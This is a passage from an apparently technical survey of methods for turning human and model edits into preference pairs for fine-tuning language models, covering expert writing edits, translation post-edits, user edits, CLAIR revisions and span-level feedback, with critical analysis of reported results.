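Annotators can't check whether a sentence is a cliché the way they can check a description against a picture, so Chakrabarty and colleagues first had to find out what experts object to. Eight writers with graduate training in creative writing edited 25 model-written paragraphs each and described every fault in their own words. The researchers merged their 50 labels into seven categories, which 18 writers then used to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction. The paragraphs came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, all released in 2024 and since superseded. The writers made 8,035 edits and needed a category outside the seven only ten times.

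| Category | Share of edits | Example of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% | The sky "seemed to hover" becomes "hovered" |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% | One long sentence about a drunk friend becomes several short ones |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | 18% | An expressway described as "a concrete behemoth" simply casts "a long shadow" |
| Cliché | 17% | A feeling no longer settles on a woman "like a heavy blanket" |
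| Purple prose, lack of specific detail, inconsistent tense | 17% together | Snowflakes that "began to drift" now "drifted" |

Few of the resulting pairs are strictly minimal. About 30% of the non-deletion edits changed the meaning, according to an automatic similarity score whose cut-off Chakrabarty and colleagues admit is fuzzy. One writer replaced an opening sentence about a doctor's fall from grace with one about his gift for treating pain. A typical pair also combines about eight edits. The trainer knows which paragraph is better but not how much each edit contributed, so some of the credit-assignment problem remains.

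Experts also disagreed about what to fix. Three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs and made 9.4, 6.0 and 6.3 edits per paragraph on average. The overlap between the stretches of text they selected was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.23 when the category also had to match. All three objected to a line about numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One shortened it so that the numbers stared back, another replaced it with an image of the numbers racing one another upwards, and the third deleted it. Any of these edits might improve the paragraph, but a model trained on one writer's edits would pick up that writer's habits.

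Even so, other experts usually liked the results. Twelve of the writers, each ranking only paragraphs they had not seen before, compared three versions of 200 paragraphs: the original, a colleague's edit, and an edit by the model that had written the paragraph. Across 600 rankings, the colleague's edit came first 65% of the time and the original came last 60% of the time, so the original beat the colleague's edit in at most 35% of rankings. Assuming that the edited text is better is therefore sound on average but unsafe for any single pair.

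In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, the same researchers (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used the edits to build reward models for writing quality. They had enlarged the set to 1,282 pairs and used 1,000 of them for training. Some models were trained to pick the better of two paragraphs, with every pair presented in both orders so that position could not indicate the answer. Others were trained to predict the writers' scores. The best model matched 74% of 4,729 human judgements collected from five datasets, while general-purpose language models did little better than chance, especially when one text was by a person and the other by a model.

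The researchers also used the reward model to choose among several machine-made revisions of a draft. Nine experienced writers agreed with its preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the two scores were more than a point apart. This is a useful result from so few edits, but a person had worked on every preferred paragraph in the training pairs and on none of the rejected ones, so the reward model may have learned in part to recognise human writing.

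Annotators can also edit a response after comparing it with another. For Llama 3 (2024), Meta's annotators chose the better of two responses and could then improve it. The edited response ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. This ranking gives three possible preference pairs, but only the edited and chosen responses differ by an edit.

### Traces of the original in a post-edit

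Berger and colleagues turned translators' corrections into preference pairs because ordinary preference data was a poor option. Earlier research had found that people's choices between two translations were less reliable than their ratings on a five-point scale. As described earlier, Berger and colleagues got their best results by running SFT on the post-edits before adding a preference loss. Their explanation is that a preference loss moves the model towards translations that resemble post-edits and away from those that resemble raw machine output, but a translation can rank above its rival without being the model's top choice. Running SFT first moves translations that resemble post-edits to the top.

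The wording of a post-edit also depends on the draft. Dhaipule and colleagues measured this in 24,220 English–Hindi examples, using Translation Edit Rate. On average, the post-edits differed by 0.426 from the older system's drafts and by 0.517 from the translations of GPT-OSS 120B, the model the researchers wanted to improve. The editors had corrected the older drafts instead of translating from scratch, so they kept much of the wording. But a rate of 0.426 still means about four changes for every ten words, far more than in a minimal edit.

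If a newer model already translates better than the old system, training on these post-edits makes its phrasing more outdated. Testing can hide this damage when the post-edits also serve as reference translations, because a model that imitates them scores well and a better translation loses points for using different words. In Dhaipule and colleagues' work, automatic scores therefore ranked some methods in the reverse order of their quality. Editing fresh responses from the target model would avoid the problem, but old post-edits are attractive because somebody has already paid for them.

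### Edits that users make for themselves

People also make edits that no developer commissioned. WikiPrefs (2025) takes preference pairs from the edit history of Wikipedia, where volunteers revise one another's text to improve the encyclopaedia. Writing assistants and coding tools collect similar edits whenever a user changes a draft before using it. These edits cost the developer nothing, and they come from people with a stake in the result.

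Suppose a model writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the user edits it into $y'$. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that this single edit contains three training signals.

- The edited text is an example to imitate, so the developer can run SFT on $y'$.
- The user changed $y$ into $y'$, which suggests a preference for $y'$. The developer can use the two texts as a pair for DPO.
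- The edit distance between $y$ and $y'$ measures how much work the response caused. The developer can train a second model to predict this cost, then use reinforcement learning to make the target model write responses that need less editing.

These signals can conflict on the same edit. If a user improves a bad email but leaves it mediocre, SFT trains the model to write mediocre emails. DPO only trains it to prefer the edited version to the original, which is correct. The edit cost depends on how many words changed, whether or not the changes mattered.

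### From edits to a preference model

The usual argument for DPO starts from the Bradley–Terry model of preferences (1952), which gives every response a score and defines the probability of preferring one response to another as $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores. In the standard setting, the two responses are also sampled independently. An edit depends on the original response, so Misra and colleagues needed another way to derive the Bradley–Terry model.

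They describe the user by a probability $q(y' \mid x, y)$, the chance that someone who receives $y$ will turn it into $y'$. Let $c(x,y)$ be the average edit distance when users receive $y$. The ideal model $\pi_*$ keeps this cost low without moving too far from the reference model:

$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-c(x,y)/\tau}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model. (The paper calls it $\beta$, but here it needs a name of its own to keep it apart from the multiplier in the DPO loss.) The central assumption is the *balance equation*:

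$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_*(y \mid x)}$$

If the ideal model is nine times as likely to write $y'$ as $y$, users are nine times as likely to change $y$ into $y'$ as to make the reverse change.

The preference model follows in a few steps. The same two texts can end up in the log in two ways. Either the model wrote $y$ and the user changed it to $y'$, or the model wrote $y'$ and the user changed it to $y$. Only the first history makes $y'$ the preferred response. Leaving out $x$ to save space, the probability that $y'$ is preferred is therefore

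$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y' \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y' \mid y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,q(y \mid y')}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by the numerator, then using the balance equation to replace the ratio of the two $q$ terms, gives

$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\pi_*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_*(y')/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}}$$

By the definition of the ideal model, $\pi_*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is proportional to $e^{-c(y)/\tau}$, and the constant of proportionality cancels. This leaves

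$$P(y' \succ y) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(y) - c(y')}{\tau}\right)$$

which is a Bradley–Terry model with the score $-c/\tau$. Nothing in the derivation requires the two responses to be independent.

In the Apollo example, suppose the ideal model names Collins 90% of the time and Aldrin 10%, while the current model names Collins 20% of the time and Aldrin 80%. A user who sees Aldrin is then nine times as likely to change it to Collins as a user who sees Collins is to change it to Aldrin. Users also see Aldrin four times as often, so Collins is the preferred answer in 36 of every 37 pairs.

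This result justifies DPO, although the theory doesn't quite describe the method tested. The preference probability equals $\sigma$ of the difference between $\log(\pi_*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the two responses, so the DPO loss is lowest at the ideal model only if the loss's multiplier is 1. The proof uses that value, but the experiments tried 0.1 and 0.5. With a multiplier of 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model is ten times as far from the reference model as the ideal model is, measured by the difference in log-ratios. Practical training stops long before that, so the mismatch may not matter much.

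### When an edit is not a verdict

Taken literally, the balance equation makes the strong assumption that users sometimes make good answers worse. If nobody changed Collins to Aldrin, the ratio on the left would be infinite, and the ideal model could never write the Aldrin answer. That is reasonable when one answer is a plain mistake, but less so when the answers differ only in style and both are acceptable.

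The definition of $\pi_*$ also includes the reference model, which has a stranger consequence. Suppose two responses cause users equal work, but the current model is ten times as likely to write the first. The balance equation then implies that users change the second into the first ten times as often as the reverse. People have no reason to behave like that, since they usually don't know what else the model might have written. Misra and colleagues prove that the assumption can hold by constructing a small example in which all edits take the same amount of work, but they don't check the assumption against human edits.

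Real users also edit for reasons unrelated to the quality of the response, such as taste. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *PePe*, collected edits from people who changed the output of a live translation system to suit their own styles. They found that a model with separate parameters for each user beat the alternatives they tried on three automatic measures and in human evaluation. Taste is useful information to a developer who wants to personalise a model for one user. But when edits from many users are pooled, some users may dislike changes that others consider improvements, and DPO will average their preferences.

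A user's needs can also change between the request and the edit. A user might ask for an email proposing a meeting on Tuesday, then learn that the room is taken and change the day to Wednesday. The resulting pair ranks Wednesday above Tuesday under a prompt that asks for Tuesday. The original response was right, and the model had no information about the room.

Haste is harder to spot because it leaves fewer traces. A busy user may fix the one error that would embarrass them and leave the rest. Someone else may never read the response at all, in which case the log shows a response that needed no editing. An editor of the kind that Mirrokni and colleagues describe would have inspected that response and confirmed it, but a log can't distinguish approval from neglect. The effect depends on the signal:

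| What the user did | SFT on the final text | DPO on the pair | Edit distance as a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never read the response | Reinforces it | No effect, because the texts are identical | Treats it as perfect |
| Fixed one fault out of four | Teaches the other three | Ranks the pair correctly, and the shared faults mostly cancel | Treats it as nearly perfect |
| Changed Tuesday to Wednesday after the plan changed | Teaches the wrong day | Teaches the wrong day | Records a small fault where there was none |

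DPO works best in this table, although it can't fix the last case. Edit distance looks the least reliable. Even among Chakrabarty and colleagues' professional writers, who read every paragraph closely, it was only weakly correlated with the writer's quality score for the unedited paragraph (−0.31, or about a tenth of the variation).

### A trial with simulated users

Misra and colleagues also derive limits on how well each signal can work. SFT learns to produce texts like the edited ones, so its outputs can't be better than those texts. Suppose the user turns any draft into the ideal response with probability at least $p$. The distribution of edited texts is then at most $1-p$ times as far from the ideal model as the distribution of original responses. If $p$ is 0.2, the edited texts may be up to 80% as far away, and more data won't close that gap. DPO doesn't have this limit, but its guarantee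 holds only if the logged pairs cover the kinds of response that the trained model might produce.

To test this, they used the language model Qwen 3 32B as a simulated user. It edited summaries and emails by Llama 3.1 8B to satisfy preferences that the target model was never given, such as "second person narrative" or the use of bullet points. The preferences depended on the type of source article, so the target model had to infer which ones applied. A "strong" user edited for every preference on the list, while a "weak" user edited for only a few each time. The training logs held 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails for each type of user.

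They compared SFT, DPO and two combinations of them. The first combination trains one model on the sum of the DPO loss and a weighted SFT loss. The second keeps the SFT, DPO and summed-loss models and uses a bandit algorithm to choose one for each new request. The algorithm tries all three, tracks how much editing each one causes, and increasingly chooses the one that causes the least.

In the test, a strong user edited 200 new responses from each method. The table shows the average edit distance divided by response length, so lower is better.

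| Method | Summaries, strong user's log | Summaries, weak user's log | Emails, strong user's log | Emails, weak user's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and SFT losses added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit choice among trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

SFT behaved as the theory predicts. On summaries, it nearly halved the amount of editing when it learned from the strong user but barely reduced it when it learned from the weak one. Partial edits harmed DPO less, but on summaries it did worse than no training in one case and only slightly better in the other. The DPO and summed-loss models also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off the repetition before measuring any of the methods.

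Adding the two losses worked best for summaries by a wide margin. For emails, it only matched DPO on the strong user's log and did much worse on the weak user's. Misra and colleagues favour the bandit because it had the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best method, but that shortfall was only slightly smaller than the summed loss's, at 0.159 against 0.161. The gap was a little larger when Llama 3.3 70B played the user in the test, at 0.086 against 0.096. The bandit also loses some performance because it sends some of its 200 requests to models that turn out to be worse.

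The case for combining imitation with preference is stronger than the case for either method of combining them, and Berger and colleagues' translation results also support the combination. The third signal, edit distance, remains untested as a training objective. Misra and colleagues used it to guide the bandit and to score the methods, but they did not train a model to reduce it because their algorithm for doing so was too difficult to implement.

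The simulated users also had few of the failings of real users. The weak user imitates someone who fixes only part of a response, but neither simulated user ever skipped reading a response or changed its request. Misra and colleagues leave a study with human users to future work.

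## Improvement edits written by a stronger model

Human editors are too slow and expensive to revise tens of thousands of responses, so researchers have used language models instead. The most direct test of this approach is *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, by D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues. In their method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), a stronger model edits the target model's answers.

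### How CLAIR makes a pair

The target model $M$ answers a prompt $x$, and its answer becomes the rejected response. The stronger model then edits that answer to produce the preferred response:

$$y_l = M(x), \qquad y_w = \text{Reviser}(x, y_l)$$

No judge compares the two texts. The label rests on the assumption that the reviser's changes are improvements.

The prompt gives the reviser the role of a teacher who must "minimally improve a student's answer". The reviser must make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, while copying exactly every part that needs no correction. It writes out its reasoning first, then the corrected answer, which must not mention that it is a correction. Otherwise, the preferred responses might contain phrases such as "in this corrected version", and the target model could learn to write them.

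These instructions partly conflict. Correcting a wrong number takes a one-word change, but a reviser can nearly always find a way to make a paragraph more engaging. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives the number of Parisian restaurants as two instead of three in the second line of its answer. GPT-4-turbo corrects the number and keeps the outline but also improves other details, so the resulting pair mixes a factual correction with matters of taste.

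The researchers discarded revisions that ignored the required format or changed the length of the answer too much. A large change in length usually meant that GPT-4-turbo had misunderstood the task. About 29,000 of the 32,000 prompts yielded a usable pair, so the "32K" in the paper's headline claim refers to the prompts rather than the pairs.

### Four datasets from the same prompts

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built three other datasets from the same UltraFeedback prompts. The table also gives the average Jaccard overlap and average edit distance in characters between the two responses in each pair.

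| Dataset | Preferred response | Rejected response | Jaccard overlap | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4-turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | 0.43 | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | The better of two Llama answers, according to GPT-4-turbo | The worse one | 0.39 | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | The better of two answers from other models, using UltraFeedback's labels | The worse one | 0.18 | 1,203 |
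| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4-turbo's own answer, written from scratch | Llama's answer | 0.24 | 1,607 |

CLAIR differs from the on-policy judge dataset in two ways, because its preferred responses are edits and a stronger model wrote them. If CLAIR did better, the reason might just be that GPT-4-turbo knows more than Llama. Stronger Preferred is the key control because its preferred responses also come from the stronger model but are not edits. If only the stronger model's knowledge mattered, CLAIR and Stronger Preferred should work about equally well.

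Developers still use the Stronger Preferred method to build pairs. *FairJudge* (2026), which trains a model to judge answers, takes its preferred judgements from a stronger teacher model and its rejected ones from the current judge or a weaker one.

The table also shows that CLAIR's edits are only loosely "minimal". The paper claims that CLAIR produces the closest pairs "by a wide margin", which is true compared with Stronger Preferred but not with the on-policy pairs. Two answers that Llama wrote independently have an overlap of 0.39, only slightly less than an answer and its revision. The average distance between an answer and its revision is 1,108 characters, equivalent to rewriting a long paragraph.

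### Results by dataset and loss

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with five losses: DPO, SFT on the preferred responses, KTO-pair (a paired version of the earlier KTO loss), and two new losses, APO-zero and APO-down. APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, while APO-down lowers both but lowers the rejected one more. The researchers ran each training run for 18 epochs and saved and tested a checkpoint after each epoch.

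Their main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. GPT-3.5-turbo checks whether the model's answer matches the known one. They used two versions with different questions, from June and August 2024. Before the extra training, Llama scored 41.45% on the June version and 40.5% on the August version. The table shows the average change over all 18 checkpoints, in percentage points, with June before the slash and August after it.

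| Loss | CLAIR | On-policy judge | Off-policy judge | Stronger Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −1.68 / +2.77 | +0.56 / +2.71 | −0.74 / +2.85 | −6.94 / −4.40 |
| SFT | −1.63 / +0.92 | −0.91 / +2.55 | −1.63 / +0.42 | +0.49 / +2.73 |
| KTO-pair | +0.79 / +2.92 | −0.51 / +1.13 | −2.89 / +1.18 | −5.21 / +0.50 |
| APO-zero | +2.93 / +4.39 | +0.02 / +2.19 | −1.99 / +1.26 | −2.72 / −12.02 |
| APO-down | −5.22 / −3.61 | +1.60 / +3.06 | +0.64 / +3.52 | −12.51 / +0.16 |

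CLAIR with APO-zero had the highest average in both months. Its best checkpoint gained 7.65 points in June, which closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4-turbo.

These figures come from the journal version of April 2025, which has the same headline result as the 2024 preprint. The preprint gave CLAIR with SFT the same June scores as on-policy pairs with SFT, probably through a copying error, and the journal version replaces them. Both versions list the best June checkpoint for off-policy pairs with SFT at −1.95, below the average of −1.63, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

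CLAIR beat the Stronger Preferred control with DPO, KTO-pair and APO-zero in both months, by 15 points or more in one case. With these loss functions, training on answers the stronger model wrote from scratch mostly hurt performance. Access to a stronger model's answers therefore can't by itself explain CLAIR's gains.

With SFT, which never uses the rejected response, the order was reversed, and Stronger Preferred beat CLAIR in both months. The revisions did better than GPT-4-turbo's own answers only with losses that compared them with the originals. This supports the case for contrast, because revisions that were simply better texts should also have been better examples to imitate.

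The on-policy pairs were nearly as close as CLAIR's, so closeness can explain little of the difference between the two datasets. A more likely reason is that GPT-4-turbo could correct mistakes that appeared in both of Llama's samples, whereas a judge could only choose one of the samples. CLAIR seems to have worked because it combined a stronger model's corrections with keeping the two responses in each pair similar.

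### How much weight the headline can bear

The 7.65-point gain comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, which the researchers selected using the same test they used to report the gain. The average gain across checkpoints in that run was 2.93 points, with a standard deviation of 1.98. If 18 scores varied randomly around that average with that spread, the highest would typically be about 6.5. This is only a rough guide because successive checkpoints of one run aren't independent, but it suggests that much of the 7.65-point gain could come from selecting the best checkpoint.

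Averages give a fairer comparison, though choosing the best loss for each dataset still involves some selection:

| Dataset | Best checkpoint, June | Best average, June | Best checkpoint, August | Best average, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 7.65 | 2.93 | 5.95 | 4.39 |
| On-policy judge | 4.65 | 1.60 | 5.35 | 3.06 |
| Off-policy judge | 2.70 | 0.64 | 4.80 | 3.52 |
| Stronger Preferred | 2.45 | 0.49 | 5.05 | 2.73 |

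CLAIR is first in every column, but its lead over the on-policy pairs at the best checkpoints shrinks from 3.0 points on the June questions to 0.6 on the August ones. Its average lead is 1.3 points in both months. A score on the 988 June questions has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, although comparing models on the same questions removes some of that error. The paper's standard deviations describe checkpoints within a single run, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

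The choice of loss mattered more than the choice between CLAIR and on-policy pairs. With plain DPO, the revisions lowered the June average by 1.68 points, while the on-policy pairs raised it by 0.56. On the August average, the two datasets performed almost equally. A developer who switched to CLAIR but kept DPO would therefore have gained little. The revisions also did badly with APO-down, which suits cases where the target model already writes better responses than the preferred ones.

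More than half of the headline gain came from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. By the paper's breakdown, the best CLAIR checkpoint answered about 75 more of the 988 June questions correctly than the original model, and about 40 of those were from TriviaQA, where the score rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. The score on MMLU, which tests academic subjects, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. Edits to answers about other things probably didn't teach the model much trivia. The training may instead have changed how readily it stated facts it had already learned, or how it phrased them for the grader. The best checkpoint for each of the other datasets also scored higher on TriviaQA and lower on MMLU than the original model, so this pattern isn't specific to revisions.

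On the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, on-policy pairs did better than revisions, with a best gain of 7.63 points against 5.08 for CLAIR. When both datasets were used with APO-zero, the gains were closer, at 5.51 and 5.08. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust this benchmark less because its judge has no correct answers to consult. They also argue that its length correction can fail when a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, since there are then no short answers for estimating the effect of length. Because of cost, they ran it only on the two checkpoints from each run that had done best on MixEval-Hard. These reservations are fair, but judging open-ended answers also covers clarity and engagement, which the reviser was instructed to provide and MixEval-Hard hardly measures.

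The experiment leaves open how large a revision should be. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest building several versions of the dataset, each revised more heavily than the last. This would separate the effect of a precise contrast from the effect of added quality better than a single control can.

### Revising with a reference answer

CLAIR's reviser has to find the mistakes by itself. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, made the task easier by starting from an existing preference pair. They gave GPT-4 both responses and told it to change only the undesirable parts of the rejected one, using the preferred one as a guide. They then used the edited text as the new preferred response, kept the rejected response unchanged, and discarded the old preferred response.

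For question answering and mathematics, the guide was the dataset's correct solution, and the target model, a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, wrote the rejected response. For chat, the guide and the rejected response both came from UltraFeedback, and the target model was a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. Jiang and colleagues also designed a loss that gives extra weight to the tokens that differ between the two responses, so the table separates the effect of the data from the effect of the loss. The first two score columns give average accuracy, and the last gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval.

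| Pairs | Loss | Questions | Mathematics | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | DPO | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 |
| Original pairs | Weighted | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |
| Rejected response improved, with guide | DPO | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 |
| Rejected response improved, with guide | Weighted | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |
| Rejected response improved, no guide | Weighted | 64.3 | 49.2 | 19.8 |
| Preferred response made worse, with guide | Weighted | 64.6 | 48.7 | 18.9 |
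| Preferred response made worse, no guide | Weighted | 63.9 | 48.6 | 17.6 |

With plain DPO, editing the data raised all three scores, which is encouraging because CLAIR's revisions had helped little with plain DPO. But the large gain on AlpacaEval depends on the length correction. The model trained on edited pairs wrote answers about a quarter shorter, and its raw win rate fell from 14.8% to 14.4% on AlpacaEval and from 17.6% to 16.8% on Arena-Hard. A Mistral model, by contrast, improved on all three chat measures. CLAIR with DPO added nearly 1,000 characters to the average answer, so training on revisions can make answers longer or shorter.

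The guide added 2.6 points on AlpacaEval and less than a point on the other tests. Jiang and colleagues explain that without a guide, the reviser sometimes makes mistaken changes. The strength of the reviser mattered even less. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct replaced GPT-4 as the reviser, with a guide, the scores were 64.6, 49.4 and 21.8.

Two further tests suggest that the benefit came from the edits themselves rather than from overlap between responses alone. In one, the target model wrote each rejected response by continuing from the opening words of the preferred one, so the two shared a beginning but had no deliberate contrast. DPO did slightly worse on these pairs than on the original pairs, scoring 60.9% on questions against 61.3%.

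In the other test, the researchers sorted 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, divided them into six equal groups and trained a separate model on each. Without editing, the closest group gave the lowest win rate, 7.7%, and the third-closest gave the highest, 10.5%. This fits Huang and Goyal's finding that samples that happen to be close are often about equally good. After GPT-4 edited the pairs, every group did better, and the closest one rose to 10.8%. Editing reduced the average edit distance in that group only from 0.57 to 0.45 on a fractional scale, so these edits were no more minimal than CLAIR's.

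### Making an answer worse, step by step

In the last two rows of the table, GPT-4 made the preferred response worse instead of improving the rejected one. Compared with the original pairs under the same weighted loss, these adversarial edits helped on questions but made little difference in mathematics. Jiang and colleagues suspect that models trained to write well are poor at imitating realistic mistakes. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning, GPT-4's improved responses scored 0.88 against the preferred responses they were meant to resemble, while its worsened responses scored 0.73 against the rejected ones.

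Another explanation is possible for questions and mathematics, where the improved pairs kept the target model's own mistakes as the rejected responses. The damaged pairs instead used mistakes that GPT-4 had made up, which the target model might never make. The experiment can't separate the effect of using real mistakes from the difficulty of writing good artificial ones.

In *Learning Preference Model for LLMs via Automatic Preference Data Generation*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had already used a model to damage answers. Their system, AutoPM, had GPT-3.5 make a good answer worse in one to three steps. Each step deleted something useful, substituted something inappropriate or inserted something irrelevant. For a question about the first satellite, one step might cut the details about Sputnik 1 and the next might add that the Moon is a satellite of the Earth. Any two versions could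 form a pair, with the earlier one preferred, so three edits gave four versions and up to six pairs.

The sequence of edits was meant to produce answers of intermediate quality. If every pair contains one good answer and one terrible one, a reward model can learn only to separate good from terrible, which is little help in ranking two decent answers.

AutoPM also shows the risk of assuming that a model's edits had their intended effect. An expert checked a sample of the edited pairs and found that the answer labeled as better was in fact better in only 79% of them. The two answers were comparable in 19%, and the label was reversed in 2%. The method did not work at all for some prompts, because a fabricated and exaggerated answer may be perfectly good when the user has asked for a story. CLAIR's labels depend on the same assumption, although its reviser was stronger and had the easier task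 of improving a text.

Huang and colleagues trained reward models on a mixture of these sequences and pairs written without editing. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, using their reward model to choose among ten Vicuna-13B answers gave a truthful answer 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice. The edited sequences were not solely responsible for the improvement. On another test, of about 200 comparisons, pairs for which GPT-3.5 wrote a good and a bad answer side by side had already brought accuracy to 76%, and the full mixture reached 83%.

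### Models that revise their own answers

A developer training the most capable model available has no stronger model to revise its responses, so the model would have to revise its own. Anthropic tried self-revision in *Constitutional AI* (2022) to train an assistant that was harmless without being evasive, without using human labels for harmful answers. The model answered a prompt, criticised its answer against a short list of written principles, and revised it.

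Constitutional AI produced both original responses and revisions, which could have formed improvement pairs, but Anthropic used the revisions for SFT and did not pair them with the originals. Its preference pairs came from a later stage, in which the fine-tuned model wrote two new answers and a model judged which was better. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* groups this work with methods that "create preferences through revisions", although Constitutional AI's preference pairs did not include the revisions.

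To turn such revisions into pairs, one would only need to keep the original answer as the rejected response. Self-revision could also avoid a mismatch in CLAIR, where the original is in the target model's style and the revision is partly in GPT-4-turbo's. Before training, Llama assigned much lower probabilities to the revisions than to its own answers. Training narrowed the gap, but Llama still assigned higher probabilities to the originals on held-out pairs. Revisions in the model's own words would probably be closer in probability to the originals before training.

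A model can correct only the mistakes it recognises. If it has learned that Aldrin stayed in orbit, it will leave his name in the Apollo answer and perhaps improve the wording around it. The pair would then reward the better wording. A reference answer, like those Jiang and colleagues supplied, would remove much of this problem for questions with known solutions, because the reviser could copy the correction. It would help less with open-ended requests, where one good answer doesn't show which parts of another are wrong.

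The other safeguard is to check that each revision is an improvement before using it. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) builds this check into the training of a critic, a model that writes comments to guide revisions. A judge compares the initial and refined responses, and the critic learns from its verdicts. In an experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the critic, a self-rewarding version performed about as well as versions with stronger judges, and the most accurate judge on a standard benchmark didn't produce the best critic. A developer without a stronger model may therefore still be able to screen revisions usefully. However, a model that judges its own revisions could approve errors it missed while writing them.

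## Edits that follow human feedback on marked faults

A model revising alone may miss faults, and human editing is slow, so in some methods a person points out the faults and a model edits the response.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes an early version of this method. A person comments on a model's output, a model writes several refinements based on the comment, and the developer fine-tunes on the best one. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) applied the method to summaries of up to 5,000 Reddit posts, asking annotators to comment on each summary's most important shortcoming. The method used SFT and needed the largest models of the time. In a test where the feedback named up to three offensive words to remove from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence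 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the 6.7-billion-parameter version.

### From marked spans to a chain of versions

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to turn marked faults into preference pairs. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered demanding questions about a document, such as a restaurant review or a research paper. Annotators read two answers to each question and highlighted the spans (stretches of text) they liked or disliked. For each span, they ticked reasons from a list, for example that it was factually wrong, repeated itself or misrepresented the source. They also chose the better answer, as in an ordinary comparison.

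Llama then received its own answer, one annotator's marks and reasons, and the source document. Working from left to right, it wrote a series of complete versions, each fixing one more disliked span. It could adjust nearby text to keep the answer coherent. The researchers used edit distance to find series in which a single step changed several places, and had the model rewrite those series.

Suppose Llama answers the Apollo prompt and an annotator marks two faults: "Great question!" adds nothing, and "Buzz Aldrin" is wrong.

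| Version | Text | Fault fixed in this step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Great question! Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, and Buzz Aldrin stayed in orbit. | None (the original) |
| 1 | Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, and Buzz Aldrin stayed in orbit. | Useless opening |
| 2 | Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, and Michael Collins stayed in orbit. | Wrong astronaut |

The chain yields two stepwise pairs, with version 1 preferred to version 0 and version 2 preferred to version 1. The developer can instead pair version 2 with version 0, which gives a single full-rewrite pair that mixes both corrections. Version 1 names the wrong astronaut but is still preferred to version 0, which makes the same mistake.

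The real dataset has 277 annotated answers with 1,303 disliked spans, each of which gives one step. Annotators marked an average of 4.7 dislikes per answer but only about one like for every two answers. They agreed moderately on which answer was better (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and hardly at all on the exact spans and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that annotators didn't have to mark every fault, so they might well agree with marks they didn't make. That is plausible, but the pairs still reflect what only four annotators tend to notice.

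Marking added little time, probably because annotators spend most of their effort reading the two long answers either way. The full procedure took them 455 seconds per pair of answers, against 419 seconds for a plain comparison. By contrast, Chakrabarty and colleagues' professional writers needed about seven minutes to edit one paragraph. A plain comparison gives one preference pair, while the full procedure gives 10.4 on average. CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that the full procedure is more than nine times faster per preference pair, though they caution that different types of pair may not be equally useful.

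### What the chains taught the model

The researchers built preference pairs in several ways and trained Llama on each set. Before preference training on edited pairs, they ran SFT on the final versions of the answers. They skipped this stage for the ordinary comparisons, which have no final versions. They tried four losses on each set and kept the one that did best on validation data. They chose DPO for the comparisons and APO-down for all the edited pairs, partly because DPO on stepwise pairs could break down completely.

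Four annotators then made 263 comparisons between the models' answers to 40 new prompts, and a GPT-4 judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts. The results are Elo scores, in which a model that leads another by $R$ points should win with probability $1/(1+10^{-R/400})$.

| Training | Number of pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| SFT on final versions only | – | 1377 | 1353 |
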